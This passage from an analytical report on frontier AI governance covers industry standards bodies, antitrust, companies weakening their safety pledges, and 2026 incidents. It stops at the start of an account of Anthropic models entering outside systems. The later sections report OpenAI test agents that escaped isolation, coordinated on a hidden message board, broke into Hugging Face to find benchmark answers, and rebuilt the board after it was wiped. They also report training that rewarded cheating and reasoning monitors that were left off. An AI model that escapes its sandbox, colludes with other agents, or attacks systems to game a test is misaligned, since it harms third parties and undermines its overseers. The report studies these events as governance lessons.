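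The power to stop a release is probably the most important difference between the plans. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". One of those tools would be a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Hassabis's body could not stop a release until someone decided that its tests worked, and he did not say who would decide or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio therefore asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory review (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Without a deadline, a company that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they weren't ready.

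A review just before release would also miss the dangers of models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's plan would cover those dangers in twice-yearly risk reports.

### The talks on a shared body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

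Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Over the summer, the White House considered a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body under the SEC. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without the government, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies were considering several well-known people to run it.

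In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their AI safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had not explained what the group could do to a member that broke its rules, and it is not known to have started work by early December.

Such a body would provide the self-regulation at the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid without the government enforcement at the top. It could still be useful, since common tests would make it harder for a company to choose an easy one, and a later government could create an agency to supervise it. Until then, a member could leave to avoid an expensive delay.

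### Competition law

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, competition law is a bigger obstacle to joint delays than to shared tests, partly because courts give little weight to public safety as a justification. In late 2024 the US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left company lawyers even less sure of what was legal.

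The uncertainty has already limited cooperation against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that members had talked cautiously about how to detect distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

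Government supervision can also help with the antitrust problem. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their private telephone lines to an outside broker, partly because no agency could review such a decision. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates because the SEC supervised those rates. An AI body without a government supervisor might therefore have less protection from antitrust law than FINRA, although Congress could grant it some.

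Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies work together on six kinds of risk:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
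- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of those countries

Companies could share information and help one another in good faith. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that safety was essentially their only purpose. A court could still stop them if the government showed that their agreement would probably increase the risks overall.

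*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a good case for letting companies agree to delays. Several companies might each want to give the government more than 30 days with a new model but be afraid to do it alone. But the paper's writers are not neutral, since they had developed a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

Some of the bill's details lend some support to Hanley and Rao's claim that the industry's request for an exemption was a ruse. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for its approval, and the notices would stay secret. The bill explicitly rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts when companies share information, but not when they agree to a delay. A delay meant to protect profits would still fail the test of purpose, but only if someone found out about it. A short waiting period and a published summary of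 each notice would make abuse harder with little downside.

The bill might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because a cautious lawyer may not like an exemption that the company has to prove in court. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine House co-sponsors from both parties, but no action after the bill's introduction. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

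### Capture by the companies

An industry-funded regulator may come to serve the industry, as critics say FINRA does. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies paying their own evaluators to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that an independent majority on the board is enough, because independent members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

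Their remedy is to let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe, and to have public-interest institutions run the evaluations. Companies would also promise funding and access for several years at a time, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. Ayres and Braithwaite went further, proposing that public-interest groups see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and have the same right to sue. Hassabis's plan would give the open-source community seats on the board, but it includes nothing like a right to sue.

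Supporters of supervision can reply that the companies already write their own rules. OpenAI makes this point and argues that a serious public framework should reduce the concentration of power. A partly captured regulator could be better than none, but it could also be worse if its approval reassured the public and removed the pressure for a stronger law.

### Smaller competitors

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that harmed start-ups. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who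 was writing them. Sacks was friendlier to Hassabis's plan, preferring it over direct government regulation of frontier AI.

Compliance does burden small companies more. If it costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million spends 10%. Anthropic's thresholds would spare most start-ups, and Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier. These exemptions answer much of the objection, but a start-up would have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

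Exempt companies could lose customers too. Hassabis expects designated frontier developers to gain "significant prestige", and a bank might prefer to buy a model from one of them even for work that carries no catastrophic risk. Letting smaller developers help write the standards would reduce these problems but not remove them, because a test thorough enough to be useful will always cost money.

### Secrecy and foreign developers

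A body that tested every frontier model would hold dangerous information, such as which model can help make a weapon and how someone got past its safeguards. Foreign spies would want it, and governments might classify so much that outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were strict. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a simple rating, giving the developer the detailed findings and classifying only the most dangerous details. This seems workable, since the public can learn that a model failed without learning how to misuse it. The public would learn much less from Google's confidential audits.

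An American body would also have limited power abroad. Hassabis would apply its rules to any frontier model released in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Google wants other governments to accept the body's verdicts automatically. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Sam Altman prefers an American-led international forum. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to distrust an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats on it for allied governments. Foreign armies would have no reason to submit their models in any case.

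The problem is hardest in the case of China. Meserole testified that America's lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months, partly because of distillation. A 30-day delay would therefore use up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same speed. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers can't distil a model until they have access to it. But companies would have to coordinate their delays, since access to any one comparable model might be enough.

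### Questions of fact

Supporters of self-governance, their critics and supporters of supervision disagree partly about who should hold power, but much of the dispute is about facts. If companies keep their safety pledges when a competitor pulls ahead, a supervisor would add little. If they don't, a voluntary review like Hassabis's may fail before it becomes mandatory. It also matters whether safeguards work when companies use them, because a regulator can't make a safeguard effective by ordering a company to install it.

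A company's board, its owners or an outside evaluator might be able to restrain it without a new agency. The test is whether any of them has stopped a company from doing something profitable. Other hazardous industries have had their own regulatory bodies for decades, and their records should show whether members obey and whether supervisors use their powers. The value of supervision also depends on whether real governments, with their staff shortages and policy changes, would do better than the companies.

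## Whether firms keep their safety pledges under competition

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four covered labelling AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

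The July text covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to a company that was behind until it caught up. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both were meant to last until laws on the same subjects took effect. But nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments, and none of the commitments required a company to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

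### How well the firms kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

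The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple only 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Chris Meserole runs. The Forum's reports on good practice may have helped them score well, but these companies also had the most advanced models and probably the most reason to look responsible.

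The weakest area was the security of model weights, which is one of the conditions for containing catastrophic risk. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual results. The companies also did badly on sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it privately, and only these two had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is good practice but also advertises the models.

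A company that scored zero may still have acted without disclosing it. Public reporting was only one of the eight commitments, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Still, at least one company met each of the three requirements on model weights and said so publicly, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves.

The scores may also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either.

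Even an accurate score could not show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, suited to each company's business, with a public progress report after about six months. That would make compliance easier to check, but it would not show whether a company would keep a promise if doing so meant falling behind a competitor, because the 2023 commitments rarely put companies in that position.

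### How a frontier safety framework works

The Seoul promises of May 2024 were more demanding, because they included potentially halting development. Companies carry them out through their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic had already published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months. The Seoul promises therefore extended an existing practice to more companies.

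The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with weapons in roughly this order:

1. The company sets a threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Staff test how close a model is to the threshold.
3. If the model reaches it, or might have, the company adds safeguards. These include filters that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and extra protection for the weights.
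4. The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

It is hard to measure how much risk a model poses. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge (Anthropic, 2026). It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

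Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards. A company worried about falling behind could have chosen not to, and nobody could have shown that it had broken its policy. So a framework leaves a lot to the judgement of the company's leaders, even if they follow it exactly.

Under some frameworks, breaching a safety threshold does not necessarily stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether anyone could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

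### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic's framework has the longest public record of changes. These are the main ones that reduced what the company had to do.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full reassessment after six months of improvements to a model, up from three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently leads to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones; early forms of the ability did not need the stricter safeguards |
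| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | For weapons, tricking a model past its safeguards is a likelier danger than theft |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | One company can't make the whole industry safe |
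| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

Most of these reasons are sensible individually, and some other changes made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Since February 2026 it has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and in April it let the trust that helps oversee the company request an outside review. The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic relaxed its stricter security standard in the same month that it first had to apply it.

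The most important rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy came in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the old promise in the same way. The new policy sets out safety measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

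Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in safety and more interested in competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to take the precautions needed for the most advanced models. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks that protecting model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence agencies is not currently possible and would probably need government help. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

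This is the displacement argument applied between firms. It concerns safety as well as money, because a careful developer that stops may lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. That could well happen, but Anthropic conceded in the new policy that it had not happened yet. The company gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too great a disadvantage, roughly as critics of self-governance had predicted.

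Anthropic deserves some credit for removing the promise openly. It could have kept the promise but defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, which it said would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Removing the promise before the time came to keep it also meant that Anthropic did not break it. For the same reason, a study like Wang and colleagues' would miss the change if it compared a company's behaviour only with its latest policy.

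### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally dangerous model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, it promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

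None of this covers a race against a careless competitor that is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams, the leader has the strongest reason to cut its precautions in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The second promise also depends on every relevant competitor having convincing safeguards. If there are four competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of having them, the probability that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all of them do, but companies keep many of their safeguards secret.

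Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research. Anthropic counts a model as this capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include AI's own work. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second test would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster but something else kept overall progress from speeding up. A model could be very dangerous, for example by helping people make weapons, without meeting either test.

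For weapons, Anthropic now promises less than it recommends. If a model could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers should protect it even against well-funded attackers. But for such a model, the company itself promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones and apply them to more kinds of use. It expects to exceed this minimum and may well do so, but the minimum matters most under competitive pressure.

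The policy has had some success. Anthropic says the original promise led it to develop better filters, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Some other companies introduced similar filters. Anthropic has replaced some of the old requirements with published goals that it can revise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one of these in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system at least as good at finding ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its reward programme combined. This was a difficult research problem that the company had been only moderately confident of solving. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and better testing doesn't stop the company from releasing a product that is ready to sell.

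Anthropic's record is better than its critics sometimes suggest. It kept an expensive promise when it could afford to, and used that promise to get engineers and managers to take safety work seriously. The promise to stop was different because its cost had no obvious limit.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had made its own exception for competitors ten months earlier. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would change the level of risk the world already faced. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe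 harm.

These conditions are useful, particularly the announcement, because a company would be embarrassed to say it was lowering its standards to match a careless competitor. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if safeguards were not ready in time, though it also allowed other measures. In February 2025 the company began to describe its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It argued that one company's precautions protect society only if the others take them too. Later revisions widened the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models that Google uses internally, but its commitment to pausing is now weaker than in the first version.

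The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Conditional promises worked in Han and colleagues' simulation, where developers could punish those who broke them. The companies' exceptions have no penalty attached, and one can trigger another. If three firms will each relax a rule when a competitor does, one careless release could lead all three to relax it. Publishing such an exception probably also reduces the trust that Askell and colleagues thought cooperation needed.

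It is harder to tell how much competition caused the changes. The companies blamed it, but they also had other reasons for revising their frameworks, such as unreliable tests. They may also have preferred an explanation that put the fault on others. The changes show that a company can easily rewrite a voluntary framework it no longer wants to follow.

Pledges can also influence law. Anthropic and GovAI both say the frameworks helped shape legislation in California, New York and the European Union. If so, a pledge might have done some good even if the firm later weakened it.

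### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Two of these areas, the quality of safety frameworks and existential safety, are especially relevant to catastrophic risk. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling much more advanced AI.

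| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The frameworks had become more detailed, partly because legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe. But the reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision. The overall grades had not improved much since the previous winter. Meta's grade went up, while the grades for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek went down.

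The grades are the opinions of seven reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A different panel might well have given Anthropic a B or a D.

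The evidence was also uneven, because five companies answered the institute's questions about matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The reviewers could give a company credit only for what they knew about, so some of the low grades may reflect secrecy. Mistral, which publishes its model weights, complained that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. This is fair for ordinary business use, but a criminal who downloads a model is unlikely to add safety controls.

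The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since it doesn't depend on how strict the reviewers were. Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, using a very different method. Both studies have the weakness of relying heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

The institute's finding about pledges to pause doesn't depend much on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The index also reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. None offered to stop first or said exactly what should start or end a pause.

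### Anthropic's decision to wait

By September 2026 Dario Amodei had changed his mind about how fast his company should go. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of advanced models from the simpler ones of the time. Now that they could learn a great deal from current models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was worried because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

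Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step didn't require it to slow down. The same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after a security failure.

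Anthropic then slowed both the training and the release of its models. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model from November until at least January, to allow more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

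Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a leading company will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down without any new law. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

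The effect on safety is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a far longer slowdown, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed, so its researchers can keep improving their methods and then use them in January (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought that the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect, but even a week would be a short postponement.

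Such forecasts are very uncertain, and they measure only how long the dangers are postponed. The delay could be more valuable if Anthropic uses the time well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may matter more than the six-week delay because they could continue after training starts.

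Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months, assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

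The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how competition affects a company that wants to be careful. By itself, Anthropic is trying a waiting period between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one its chief executive thinks everyone should adopt. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new idea. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage.

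Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that it made an expensive accident less likely. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. One morning's trading can't settle whether shareholders will always punish caution, but it is some evidence that they won't.

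Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If this criticism influenced the decision, public pressure can affect a company even when its written policy does not require it to act.

Amodei explains Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for measures that cost little, and the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports it, but companies also followed one another in weakening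 those frameworks.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which makes its competitors race faster too. This is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he believes they are. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example to some extent without being first. It is hard to know whether Anthropic has had more effect by setting an example or by speeding up the race, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

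Anthropic's framework did not require the November delay, so the company can end it at any time. Anthropic has said it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Waiting will be harder if a competitor has released a better model by then.

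## Whether firms' internal safeguards held in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Meta said its models had done the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their agents' usual safeguards for these hacking tests to measure the most the models could do. Safety therefore depended on the barriers around the tests and on staff noticing when one had failed.

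### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and began to divide up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release.

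The attack was much larger than it first seemed. METR, one of the two research groups that investigated it, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

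Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the marking software would also check how they had found it. This did not raise their scores. A few agents refused to take part. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

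| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; its repairs wipe the message board, and testing resumes |
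| 8 July | Agents have rebuilt the message board |
| 10 July | Agents begin using other people's Hugging Face credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the models were its own |

OpenAI's staff therefore had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the message board existed, although another team had seen an agent using it more than a month earlier. A better barrier would not have got that information to the leaders.

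Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. But Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it believed for five days that it was under criminal attack, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

### Why OpenAI missed it

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the hacking evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

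OpenAI also tested the instructions and controls that it gives ChatGPT customers, and found that they could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company had originally left them out to measure the model's full ability. That was a reasonable aim, but it required much closer supervision than OpenAI provided.

Training was also partly to blame. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Some earned rewards by cheating, which would have encouraged more cheating. Leike and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2017.

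The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the case in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel identified neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. It also concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

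The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It did no forensic work of its own, gave no probability of a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They wanted more attention to ordinary corporate liability. David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, also called the incident a governance failure and argued that voluntary self-regulation was not enough (Cahoon and Sparacino, 2026, *AI Governance*).

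OpenAI's findings support both sides. The company chose to run the tests without its monitors, and its staff chose not to stop the tests on 27 June. But better management would only have caught the agents sooner, and poor management does not explain why so many of them were willing to attack a company unrelated to their task.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restricted access to the research model and began building more isolated test environments. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might well have changed the 27 June decision if that alert had been classed among the most severe.

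OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Some work took longer to resume, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It had also delayed its next major model, Astra. A headline in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* gives a separate reason for pausing work on Astra: the model had passed a "critical threshold" in hacking ability. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, though it shelved one version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

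OpenAI said the pause brought significant costs and delays to its research, and no regulator is known to have ordered it. Together with Anthropic's later training delay, the pause is good evidence that a leading firm will sometimes stop work for safety. But OpenAI stopped only after a public embarrassment, and it decided for itself when the new controls were good enough to start again.

### Anthropic's models in other companies' systems

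OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It contacted them on 27 July and published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

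The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it was able to reach had noticed anything at the time.

The three models behaved differently:

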